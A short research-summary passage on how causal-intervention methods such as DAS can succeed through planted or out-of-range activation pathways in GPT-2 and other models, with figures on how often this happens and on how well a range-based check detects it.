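Methods that search for an effective intervention can make the problem worse. Liu and Chen trained DAS on the "he" or "she" task in models with planted pathways of the more visible kind, and 81% to 100% of its successes depended mainly on those pathways. On GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers cut that share from nearly all to less than 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%.

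Planted pathways do not show how common natural ones are. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied heavily on units outside their normal ranges. The main exception was a version of DAS that could not use the most obvious directions. In one model, about 30% of its successes on the "is" or "are" task relied heavily on such units. Checking for this reliance caught 80% to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes when planted pathways pushed units out of range, but at most 2.6% when every unit stayed in range. Natural pathways that rely only on unusual combinations of in-range values could therefore be common without this check detecting them.
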